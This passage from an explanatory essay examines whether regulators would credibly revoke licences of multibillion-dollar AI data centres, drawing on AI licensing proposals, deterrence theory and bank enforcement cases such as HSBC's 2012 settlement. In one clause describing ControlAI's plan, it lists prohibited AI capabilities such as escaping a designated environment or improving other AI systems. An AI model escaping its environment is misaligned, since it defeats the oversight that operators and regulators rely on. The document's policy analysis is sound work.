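# Would a regulator revoke the licence of a data centre worth tens of billions?

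## Why large data centres would be licensed, and what losing the licence means

A licence is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, and the government that grants it can take it back. Banks and nuclear power plants operate under licences, and several proposals for limiting dangerous AI development would also require them for large AI data centres. These sites house the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models, which means building them by running enormous calculations over data. The chips also run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings are usually less than ten kilometres apart.

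Suppose inspectors under such a scheme discover that the company running a one-gigawatt site has used its chips for a training run that the licence forbids. The site cost tens of billions of dollars, lenders put up much of the money, and other companies rent capacity there. The regulator could withdraw the licence, after which nobody could lawfully operate the site under it, or it could choose a milder response to spare the lenders, the customers and the local workforce. If other licence holders expect the milder response each time, the power to close a site does little to keep them within the rules.

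Singapore has written a licensing law for data centres, but licensing schemes aimed at dangerous AI are still proposals. These proposals cover what to license in much more detail than how to punish violations.

### Why the rules would attach to chips

Software is hard to regulate because anyone can copy it at almost no cost and send it across a border. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that chips are easier to regulate because they are scarce, expensive and easy to count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that very few companies make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the nuclear goods that exporting states control through the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumes that better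 models will keep needing more computing power ("compute"), and writes that his proposals would have much less to recommend them if that stopped being true.

Regulators would measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a cluster of chips is its FLOP per second.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence, proposes a national regulator in its short plan *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and companies building on a licensed model would need an application licence. Any cloud provider or data centre operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, which would require it to track its hardware and carry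 out know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks make on account holders.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a stricter threshold. It is published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Article V would require each state to house every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a facility it has declared to a new international agency, which would monitor how the chips are used there. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and "H100-equivalent" has become the usual unit for comparing chips of different makes.) States would have 120 days to find and move the clusters, and would have to update their registers at least every 90 days after that.

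The draft counts one H100 as 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. By the same count, ControlAI's threshold is roughly 100 chips. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of chips in a commercial data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 100 would have cost about $3 million.

In notes to Article V on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the treaty's drafters explain why they set the limit at 16 H100s. At half capacity, that many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty would require a training run to be reported, and about two years to reach 10^24, where it would ban the run. A lower limit would be safer, but small clusters are hard to find. The drafters think intelligence services can easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure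 about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of the same plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why the chips have to be kept in known buildings. With present technology, inspectors cannot verify what a chip is doing unless they know where it is and can reach it, and an owner could defeat many remote checks by declining to update the chip's firmware. The paper accepts that controls built into the chips might one day make it unnecessary to gather them in known buildings, and gives two to five more years of development as the most relevant estimate of how long that would take.

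Scher and colleagues also concede that a chip limit becomes less effective over time. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below two within two years to have the same effect. They therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well, so licensing sites is only one part of their plan.

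### What the texts provide for when someone breaks the rules

ControlAI's plan has the clearest penalty clause. A regulator could revoke the licences of a developer who breaks the plan's prohibitions, delete the developer's AI systems and pursue a criminal case. The prohibitions concern what AI systems can do, such as escaping their designated environment or improving other AI systems, so an operator that skips its customer checks or loses track of 5,000 chips would not break them. The plan does not set out what would happen to that operator. It also has no scale of penalties, procedure for imposing them, right of appeal or provision for the customers of a site that closes.

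Almost all the enforcement measures in the draft treaty apply to states. If the agency's Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on the hardware. Article IX requires each state to punish domestic offenders with proportionate penalties heavy enough to deter, but only for forbidden research. The draft does not license site owners, so it has no clause for revoking a licence. A state that had promised to keep its chips in monitored facilities would have to decide for itself how to discipline the company that owned them.

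The treaty's only sentence on harm to bystanders asks states taking protective actions to minimise harm to civilians and essential services wherever practical. The notes to Article V state more confidently that data centres "can likely be shut down without much collateral damage". They give this as a reason for not banning large sites near cities, so "collateral damage" seems to mean harm to people living nearby. The notes give no evidence that a shutdown would do little harm to the businesses that depend on a site.

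Other authors leave similar gaps. Belfield writes that labs and data centres responsible for unreported training runs "may incur sanctions", depending on how culpable they are, but he does not name the sanctions there. He does describe a milder option, in which a government could refuse to let a company that breaks the rules build up a large stock of advanced chips. That works well on a company that is still buying chips, but much less well on one that has already filled its data centre. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, discusses the conditions that licences should carry but not what should follow a breach.

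ControlAI has since shifted its focus towards countries. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, because companies would put the money into better algorithms or build abroad. They prefer an international prohibition with escalating consequences for countries, including export controls and trade embargoes. Their objection also applies in part to closing a single site, because a developer that loses its site in one country may find another in a country that has not agreed to the same rules.

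### Revocation, suspension, non-renewal and conditions

*Revocation* is the permanent withdrawal of a licence. Operating the site afterwards is unlawful, but revocation alone does not confiscate any buildings or chips the company owns, so the company may sell them to another licensee. If nobody buys them, the chips still work, and somebody has to make sure that they stay off. Under the draft treaty, decommissioned chips count as working chips until the agency certifies their destruction, and the state must normally give the agency 14 days' notice before anyone moves them.

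*Suspension* withdraws the licence, or permission for one activity, until the licensee meets some condition. ControlAI's plan has no such step for data centres, but the draft treaty has two measures that amount to suspension. Under Article IV, the agency can order a pause in a training run that shows worrying capabilities. Under Article VII, if the agency decides that it cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the operator must power off the chips while inspectors confirm that they stay off. This shutdown can happen even if nobody has broken a rule, and the draft sets no limit on how long it lasts.

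*Non-renewal* means that a licence expires and the regulator declines to issue another. A regulator that wants to revoke a licence normally has to prove a violation, whereas at renewal the licensee often has to show that it still qualifies. Aguirre describes a hardware version of non-renewal, in which a chip performs a set amount of computation and then stops until it receives new permission, so a regulator would only have to withhold that permission.

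*Licence conditions* are the terms a licensee must meet to keep the licence. ControlAI's hardware tracking and customer checks are conditions. Smith would add cybersecurity standards, tests of models during and after training, and monitoring after release. The draft treaty would let the agency limit how fast chips run and how quickly they exchange data. Training needs heavy traffic between chips, so a slower network makes it harder to pass training off as ordinary use. A regulator can tighten conditions after a violation without closing the data centre, so they matter for the middle of the scale.

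### How large the sites are, and who paid for them

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment in operation. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites of a gigawatt or more would come online in 2026, each under a different large operator. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than 80,000 times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

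Cost estimates depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including about $30 billion for computing hardware (AI chips and the machines and networks around them). Per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling, the cost is nearer $30 billion. The other figures here are less well documented. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn expects sites built around Nvidia's newest systems to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, and the DeepLearning.AI article *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* uses roughly $50 billion. Tech Jack Solutions cites a May 2026 Epoch AI figure of $35 billion for an actual site, the 1.1-gigawatt New Carlisle data centre.

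About two-thirds of the money is in equipment that an owner could in principle remove and sell, so closing a data centre is less final than closing a power station. But a long suspension is still a severe penalty in this industry, whatever the statute calls it, because the equipment loses value quickly and competitors keep building. Suppose an owner writes off $30 billion of hardware evenly over five years. Each month with the power off then costs $500 million in lost value, before any interest or rent. The owner saves on electricity, but Foxconn estimates that at only about $1.3 billion a year, or some $110 million a month. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that trend holds, a site that is the largest when it is suspended in January will have half the capacity of the largest site in August.

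The owners increasingly borrow to pay for all this. Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a law firm's survey from 2026, puts new borrowing for AI in 2025 at $200 billion or more and forecasts $700 billion of capital spending in 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The main outside lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. The largest are Blackstone, Blue Owl, Apollo, Pimco and BlackRock. Banks and bondholders supply much of the rest.

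Many of these loans go to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one asset and its debt. Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana belongs to one called Beignet Investor, which is 80 per cent owned by Blue Owl and 20 per cent by Meta. Beignet Investor raised about $27 billion in loans and $3 billion in equity, and Meta rents the site from it. Meta has also promised to compensate the investors by up to $28 billion if the site's value falls below a set level. Whether that promise would apply if a regulator closed the site depends on the contract.

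CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024 against the chips and its customer contracts. Revocation would damage both forms of security, because the company could no longer fulfil the contracts and the chips would be sold in a hurry. In January 2026, four US senators warned that defaults on AI debt could spread losses through connected financial institutions and set off a wider crisis. The senators were concerned about weak revenue, but a forced closure would affect the same lenders, so a regulator considering one should expect pressure from the finance ministry.

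### Whose licence is it?

A data centre site usually has several companies in it, so phrases such as "the data centre's licence" can mislead. Quinn Emanuel describes three common arrangements. In a hyperscale data centre, one large technology company or its affiliates own both the building and the servers. In colocation, a developer provides the building and tenants install their own servers. Under GPU-as-a-service (a GPU is the type of chip most AI runs on), the customer owns no hardware and rents computing power from a cloud company.

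A data centre's owner, leaseholder and user can all be different companies. At the Abilene site, a special purpose vehicle that Blue Owl and JPMorgan financed with about $13 billion owns the facility, Oracle leases it, and OpenAI uses it. At Barker, in upstate New York, the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf is building a data centre with $3.2 billion from bondholders, and Fluidstack will lease it for ten years to run chips for AI customers. Google has agreed to pay a termination fee or take over the leases if Fluidstack defaults. If a regulator revoked Fluidstack's licence and Fluidstack stopped paying rent, Google could have to pay even though it had no part in the violation.

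Under Smith's scheme, the owner of the hardware, the developer of a model and the company that releases it could each need a separate licence. In his example, Microsoft would hold one for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for another to train a model inside them. A regulator could then choose which company to penalise, and the consequences would differ a good deal depending on that choice.

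| Licence revoked | What has to stop | Who loses first | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the land and building | Any large cluster at that address | Lenders to the building, and every tenant, guilty or not | Tenants can move their chips, if another licensed site has the space and power |
| Owner of the chips | That owner's use of the chips | The owner, and lenders with a claim on the hardware | The building can take other chips, and another licensee can buy these |
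| Cloud operator | Renting out compute | All the operator's customers at the site | The building and chips still work, and another operator could run them |
| AI developer | That developer's training, and perhaps its service to users | The developer, its investors and its users | The operator can rent the capacity to someone else |

Revoking the developer's licence does the least damage to third parties and is appropriate when the developer lied to its landlord. It is not appropriate when the operator never asked who its customers were, and it does not help when one company fills every role, as at a hyperscale site where the owner trains its own models.

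Revoking a licence can harm an innocent competitor of the offender. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 in Memphis and Anthropic as its user. If a regulator revoked SpaceXAI's licence over something SpaceXAI had done, Anthropic would lose computing power.

ControlAI would require "cloud service providers and data centres" to hold a compute licence, but this wording leaves open whether a company needs one licence for all its sites or one for each. If one licence covers every site, revoking it over a violation at one would close them all, so a regulator would be much less likely to do it.

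### Cloud regions and training campuses

The harm also depends on what the machines are used for. A cloud region is a group of data centres from which a company such as Amazon or Microsoft serves an area. Thousands of businesses may run their payroll, shops and hospital records on it, and they notice within minutes if it stops. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #5*, a newsletter from August 2026, reports that UK regulators now supervise the four cloud providers on which the country's financial system runs. The regulators describe the regime as being about resilience, not authorisation. They want the providers to keep running, and they issue no permission that they could later withdraw.

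A campus that one developer uses mainly for training is a different case. The most capable models take months to train. If the power goes off halfway, the developer loses time and perhaps a product launch, but people outside the company lose nothing they already had. On the face of it, a threat to close such a site is far more credible.

Few of the largest sites only train models or only serve customers. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data centre covers experiments, training and deployment, and the same chips can train a model and later answer customers' questions. An operator that feared closure would have a reason to serve paying customers from every campus, because each customer would make it harder for the regulator to revoke the licence.

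Under Article V of the draft treaty, states would try to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as ordinary computers, because mixed sites are harder to inspect. Separation would also make it less disruptive to revoke a licence, since a regulator could close an AI hall without shutting down payroll systems. It would not be a strict requirement, however. Operators often mix the two today, and according to the treaty's notes, separating them may be more inconvenient than monitoring a mixed site.

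Even if the buildings were separated, AI customers could still lose service. To prevent that, a regulator would have to stop training on a cluster while letting it keep serving existing models, which requires inspectors who can tell the two activities apart. Scher and colleagues make this distinction the starting point of chip monitoring and expect that, at first, it will require people with continuous physical access to the machines. If inspectors cannot tell training from serving with enough confidence, the power-off rule in Article VII applies, and customers lose service along with the developer.

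## When a threat to close a facility is believable

Closing a data centre would take computing power away from customers who had broken no rule. The company running the site knows this, and if it is considering breaking the terms of its licence, it has to guess whether the regulator would revoke the licence anyway. A threat is *credible* if whoever made it would still choose to carry it out after the violation. Economists and game theorists developed the ideas for judging credibility between the 1950s and the 1990s, mostly while studying crime, wage bargaining, nuclear weapons and inflation.

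### What the company stands to lose

The usual starting point is Becker's economics essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion penalty deters as much as a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion penalty.

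This seems to recommend huge penalties and few inspectors, because police and courts cost money and raising a penalty on paper costs almost nothing. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to impose a very large punishment with a tiny probability. But he also gives reasons to doubt that such a policy would work, including that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. English law once set the death penalty for some fairly minor crimes, and the courts seldom carried it out.

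Most punishments also hurt people other than the offender. Becker assigns each kind of punishment a coefficient, b, which is society's total loss divided by the offender's loss. For a fine, b is about zero, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. For prison, b is above one. Revoking a data centre's licence would be more like prison, since customers and workers would lose along with the company.

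Becker combines detection and conviction in one probability. With a large licensee it helps to separate them, because inspectors might prove a violation and the regulator might still decline to close the site. The company complies if

p × q × L > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation, q is the chance that it then imposes the sanction, L is the company's loss from the sanction, and G is its gain from the violation, such as finishing a powerful model months before a competitor.

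The formula assumes that a company that obeys the rules keeps its licence. If regulators sometimes close compliant sites by mistake, the threat deters less. For a company that expects a 5 per cent chance of closure if it cheats and a 4 per cent chance if it complies, cheating raises the risk of closure by only 1 percentage point.

### What the regulator stands to lose

Some threats are only statements of what the threatener would want to do anyway, such as fighting back when attacked. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) was more interested in threats that would hurt both sides if carried out, such as ramming a car that refuses to give way or calling a costly strike over a few cents. People who make such threats never want to carry them out. Once the threat has failed, carrying it out can no longer prevent anything, and both sides have an interest in finding a way to avoid it.

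After a violation at a gigawatt site, the company, its lenders, its customers and quite possibly the regulator would all prefer a settlement that kept the site open, and would disagree only about the terms. Schelling sees nothing wrong with a very large threat, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. It becomes too large only when people stop believing it, as they would if a city threatened expensive jail terms for overtime parking. The regulator need not be bluffing. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment*, a later text, that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came.

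Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same difficulty in government policy generally. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people believed that it would never pay for dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. This problem, in which a policy worth announcing beforehand is not worth carrying out afterwards, is called *time inconsistency*. A data centre operator that takes on customers to make closure harder is in the same position as these householders.

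Kydland and Prescott show exactly what goes missing from the later decision. Let x₁ be what people do at first, x₂ what they do later, π₂ the policy that the government eventually carries out, and S the welfare of society. A government deciding in advance would count the term

(∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁) × ∂x₁/∂π₂

The last factor measures how much people's early behaviour responds to the policy they expect, and the bracket measures how much that behaviour matters to society. A government that decides afterwards ignores the whole term, because the early behaviour has already happened. For a regulator, this term is the deterrent effect of revocation, which may be the main reason to revoke.

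Kydland and Prescott stress that officials who back down are neither stupid nor evil. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. An honest and competent regulator could therefore back down for what look like good reasons.

A regulator that decides case by case will impose a sanction only if

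H + R > C

where H is the harm that the sanction prevents from now on, R is the value to the regulator of a reputation for carrying out its threats, and C is the collateral harm to customers, workers, lenders and the public. H does not include damage that the violation has already done. Deterrence enters the calculation only through R.

### Why the threat weakens as the site grows

The company cannot see the regulator's estimates of H, R and C, so q is the company's guess at the chance that H + R is larger than C. Collateral harm, C, grows with the site because a larger site has more customers and usually more debt. H depends mostly on the violation. Losing track of 5,000 chips is about as dangerous at a site with 50,000 chips as at one with a million. So q falls as the site grows, unless R grows as fast as C.

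Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on deterrence. Suppose the company thinks H + R is equally likely to be any value between zero and $10 billion. Suppose also that closure costs the company four times as much as it costs everyone else, and that the chance of detection is 0.5.

| Collateral harm (C) | Company's loss (L) | Chance of closure after detection (q) | Expected loss (p × q × L) |
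| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $4 billion | 0.9 | $1.8 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | 0.5 | $5 billion |
| $9 billion | $36 billion | 0.1 | $1.8 billion |
| $9.9 billion | $39.6 billion | 0.01 | $0.2 billion |

The expected loss at first rises with the size of the site, then falls. In the last row, a company with almost $40 billion at stake has a smaller expected loss than one with $4 billion, although it probably has more to gain from cheating. If collateral harm exceeds $10 billion, the threat has no effect.

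The result assumes the same range of H + R for every site, which may be wrong. Closing the largest site in the country would impress other licensees more than closing a small one. A larger site could also train a more dangerous model, so closing it might prevent more harm. The threat becomes less believable as sites get larger only if collateral harm grows faster than these two benefits combined.

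Borrowing makes the problem worse. If lenders put up most of the money and cannot recover it from the parent company, closure costs the owners less (L falls) and outsiders more (C rises). A guarantee like Meta's for the Hyperion investors could move some of the loss back to the parent company.

### The enforcement pyramid and its critics

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes agencies whose only effective power is to withdraw or suspend a licence. A sanction such as taking a television station off the air is so drastic that using it is politically impossible and morally unacceptable except for the most extraordinary offences. Companies realise this, so a very strict law can lead to less enforcement than a moderate one. The book compares such an agency to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces, and to police officers who decline to arrest drunk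 drivers because the law makes prison mandatory.

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* recommends an *enforcement pyramid*, a set of graduated sanctions in which the regulator moves up a step when a company refuses to comply. Its example begins with persuasion and continues with a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence, and finally permanent revocation. Regulators would mostly use the lowest steps. Without the steps in between, minor offences go unpunished because every available penalty is too harsh.

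Escalating penalties also discourage stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a company that can negotiate with its regulator often does best to hold out, even when compliance would be cheap, because delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. Holding out is no longer worthwhile if the penalties rise in the meantime. This matters for AI training, where a few months of delay might be all the company needs.

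Ayres and Braithwaite want to keep revocation at the top of the enforcement pyramid because they expect that the more severe the final sanction is, the more companies will comply near the bottom, where sanctions are mild. They cite research on 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which identified a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. They admit that the data could not show how well these agencies achieved their goals. Companies may have behaved well because they feared the powers, or the agencies may have found the powers too drastic to use.

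Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, compare the pyramid with an approach that responds to an organisation's reasons for breaking the rules, and with risk-based regulation, which concentrates effort where the danger is greatest. Each approach suggests an objection to moving up one step at a time. A company that lost track of its chips through bad bookkeeping needs better records, and a series of rising fines may be a poor way to get them. If a company has started a training run that could end in disaster, the regulator should not begin with persuasion. Kolieb, in *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, addresses several drawbacks he sees in the pyramid by redrawing it as a "regulatory diamond", which makes room for rewards.

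Ayres and Braithwaite say that different industries need different sanctions, and that their example set of sanctions might not suit banking. They also want a penalty available for each level of seriousness, so a regulator could reasonably start with one of the most severe for a dangerous training run.

Braithwaite has also replied to later doubts. His web page *Responsive regulation* lists studies that he regards as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. For powerful corporations, he moved to a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which the regulator brings in other organisations as it escalates. For a data centre, these might be lenders, insurers, chip suppliers or foreign regulators. That would help an agency too weak to act alone, but it would not reduce the harm to customers if the site closed.

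### A worked example

Suppose a company would lose $40 billion if the regulator revoked its data centre's licence. The regulator could instead impose a one-year growth cap, which would let the company keep operating at its present size but not expand, at a cost to the company of $3 billion. The chance of detection is 50 per cent in both cases. The company thinks that, after proving a violation, the regulator would have a 1 per cent chance of revoking the licence and a 60 per cent chance of imposing the cap. All these figures are illustrative.

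Revocation then gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × $40 billion, or $0.2 billion. The cap gives 0.5 × 0.6 × $3 billion, or $0.9 billion. If cheating is worth $0.5 billion, only the cap deters it, although revocation would cost the company more than 13 times as much.

The order changes if the company thinks revocation is slightly more likely:

| Chance of revocation after detection | Expected loss from revocation | Expected loss from the growth cap |
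| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 3% | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 4.5% | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $0.9 billion |

The two threats are equally strong when the chance of revocation is 4.5 per cent, whatever the chance of detection. That is a low threshold, and nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one for an event that may never have happened. The cap is the stronger threat in this example only if companies are close to certain that the regulator will never revoke.

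A regulator can also keep both sanctions. If it would revoke 1 per cent of the time and impose the cap 60 per cent of the time, the expected loss is $1.1 billion, enough to deter a violation worth $1 billion that neither threat would deter alone. But the cap may also give the regulator an excuse not to revoke. Each percentage point off the chance of revocation reduces the expected loss by $0.2 billion, so if adding the cap lowered that chance from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, the total expected loss would fall slightly, from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that milder sanctions support the severe one. This is plausible where the chance of revocation was already near zero, and less so where companies already feared revocation.

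By Becker's reasoning, a company that dislikes risk will fear a small chance of ruin more than these averages suggest, and a company that enjoys risk will fear it less. A firm with a single site and large debts might take a 1 per cent chance of closure very seriously, but its owners might worry less if they expect most of the loss to fall on their lenders.

### When closure becomes credible again

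In the examples so far, closing the site prevents less harm than it causes. An imminent catastrophe reverses this. Suppose inspectors discover a training run that they believe has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Stopping it prevents an expected $10 billion of harm, which exceeds even the $9.9 billion of collateral harm in the last row of the first table. The regulator would close the site even if it didn't care about its reputation, and the company would know that.

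This doesn't make closure credible for the violations that usually come earlier, such as unreported chips or skipped customer checks. Schelling notes that someone threatened with one very large retaliation can proceed in small steps, none of which seems to justify that retaliation. Closing the site prevents much less once the company has finished the run and copied the model elsewhere. The regulator also has to recognise the danger in time, which the US nuclear regulator failed to do at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. An emergency only requires the machines to stop, which a suspension can achieve, so the danger alone does not justify permanent closure.

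Repeated dealings can also justify a sanction that does more harm than it directly prevents. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. Suppose closing a site causes $9.9 billion of collateral harm and directly prevents only $1 billion. Closing it would still be worthwhile if that persuaded other licensees to give up violations that would have done more than $8.9 billion of damage. Ayres and Braithwaite think that a single famous case in which an agency forces a powerful company to submit could have effects for years.

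The argument works best with many licensees and a regulator that expects to be around for a long time. Only a handful of companies run gigawatt sites, so closing one would deter fewer others. Officials who take the blame for the closure may have left office before the benefits arrive. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency that rarely uses its great powers is vulnerable to a court defeat or a political retreat the first time it tries. Either outcome would give companies good reason to lower their estimate of q.

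Schelling suggests building a reputation on small cases. A recipient may not believe a threat to end a foreign aid programme, because ending it would hurt both sides so much. But a donor can cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds, and the recipient soon learns that the donor carries out its threats. Others have to be able to see the penalty. In 1950 the US agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had done so, and Schelling says the announcement was not convincing. A growth cap has the same weakness unless the regulator has recorded how much computing power the site had when the cap began.

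### Taking away the choice

A government could make the threat more believable by preventing the regulator from reconsidering after a violation. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, which make any departure obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that changes to monetary and tax rules might take effect only after two years. A licensing law could likewise require revocation for certain violations, much as US law requires regulators to close banks whose capital has almost run out.

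Schelling adds that the trigger should be precise and easy to observe, even if somewhat arbitrary. For instance, a rule might punish carrying a weapon because that is easier to prove than intent to use it. For data centres, this favours triggers such as unregistered chips or disabled monitoring equipment over a judgement that a training run was dangerous.

Mandatory rules have two weaknesses here. The legislature can change them, and the imminent closure of a $40 billion site would look like the kind of emergency that Kydland and Prescott's exception allows for. Somebody also has to find that a violation occurred, and inspectors who know that their finding will close the site may describe the violation as a technical error, just as juries may acquit when the penalty seems excessive. The law then makes q close to one for every recorded violation, but violations become less likely to be recorded.

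Making the regulator independent can also make the threat more believable. Schelling suggests handing the decision to an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who isn't responsible for the other consequences. This raises R in the regulator's condition and leaves out most of C. Governments do something similar when they give an agency a narrow mandate and protect its head from dismissal. An agency that ignores collateral harm will sometimes close a site that should have stayed open, so this design suits violations serious enough to justify that risk. Ministers or courts may also overrule the agency. Schelling raises a similar problem with contracts, where someone who promises a third party to stand firm can back down if the third party agrees to release them.

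A revocation can fail because officials delay, or because the company obtains a court order that keeps everything as it is. If permission to operate expires automatically every few months unless the regulator renews it, delay works against the company. A regulator that has not finished its investigation can let the permission lapse.

But renewal is still a decision, and officials who would refuse to revoke a licence because hospitals depend on the site have the same reason to renew it. Expiry is more convincing if it comes in stages, so that a twelfth of the chips lose permission to run each month until the company complies. The harm starts small and grows, and the company can stop it at any time. Schelling makes a similar point about landlords, who find it easier to shut off a tenant's utilities than to threaten forcible eviction.

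## How bank regulators have punished banks they could not close

Bank regulators have decades of experience with licensees too important to close. A bank that closes without warning cuts customers off from their wages and savings, and may bring down other banks it owes money to. Since 2012, American authorities have caught several of the world's largest banks breaking serious laws. None of the banks in the table below lost its licence (called a charter in America).

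Most of these cases involve one of two sets of rules. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions. US sanctions forbid banks to handle dollar payments for certain countries, companies and people.

| Bank | Violation | Threat | Outcome | Sum paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSBC, 2012 | Weak checks on drug money; disguised payments for sanctioned countries | Prosecution, then perhaps a hearing on its US charter | Charges deferred for five years, with an outside monitor | $1.92 billion |
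| Standard Chartered, 2012 | Disguised payments for Iranian customers | Loss of its New York licence | Settled in eight days and kept the licence | $340 million to New York, later $327 million to other authorities |
| BNP Paribas, 2014 | Payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba | Loss of access to dollar payments | Guilty plea; some business lines lost direct dollar clearing for a year | $8.97 billion |
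| Wells Fargo, 2018 | Accounts opened without customers' consent | Limit on growth with no end date | Assets capped at $1.95 trillion until June 2025 | No fine in the capping order; $3 billion in a 2020 settlement |
| TD Bank, 2024 | Most transactions unmonitored for years | Hearing on its charter | Guilty plea; US assets capped at $434 billion | About $3.09 billion |
| Bank of America, 2026 | Late reports on more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions | Penalties for failing to fix faults named in a 2024 order | Fine and outside reviews, with no cap | $1.21 billion |

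### A settlement with HSBC

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, quotes the prosecutors' account of what HSBC did. The British bank's American subsidiary failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico and $9.4 billion in cash. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the subsidiary. Staff elsewhere in the group removed the names of sanctioned countries from payment messages so that American filters would not stop the payments.

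In December 2012 HSBC admitted all this and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps to certain terms. It forfeited more than $1.25 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, according to Lanny Breuer, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division. Prosecutors charged none of its employees.

The department's money-laundering section had recommended a harsher outcome, and Treasury emails obtained by House staff show that by early September 2012 it wanted HSBC to plead guilty. On 10 September George Osborne, the British finance minister, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in a letter that prosecuting such a bank could destabilise Europe and Asia. Officials from several agencies discussed the case by telephone the next day. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC),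 which licenses national banks, said that after a guilty plea its head would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the subsidiary's charter. The British regulator replied that HSBC was the second most systemically important bank in the world, and that even a threat to revoke the charter could cause a global financial disaster. In November the attorney general, Eric Holder, offered HSBC the deferred agreement.

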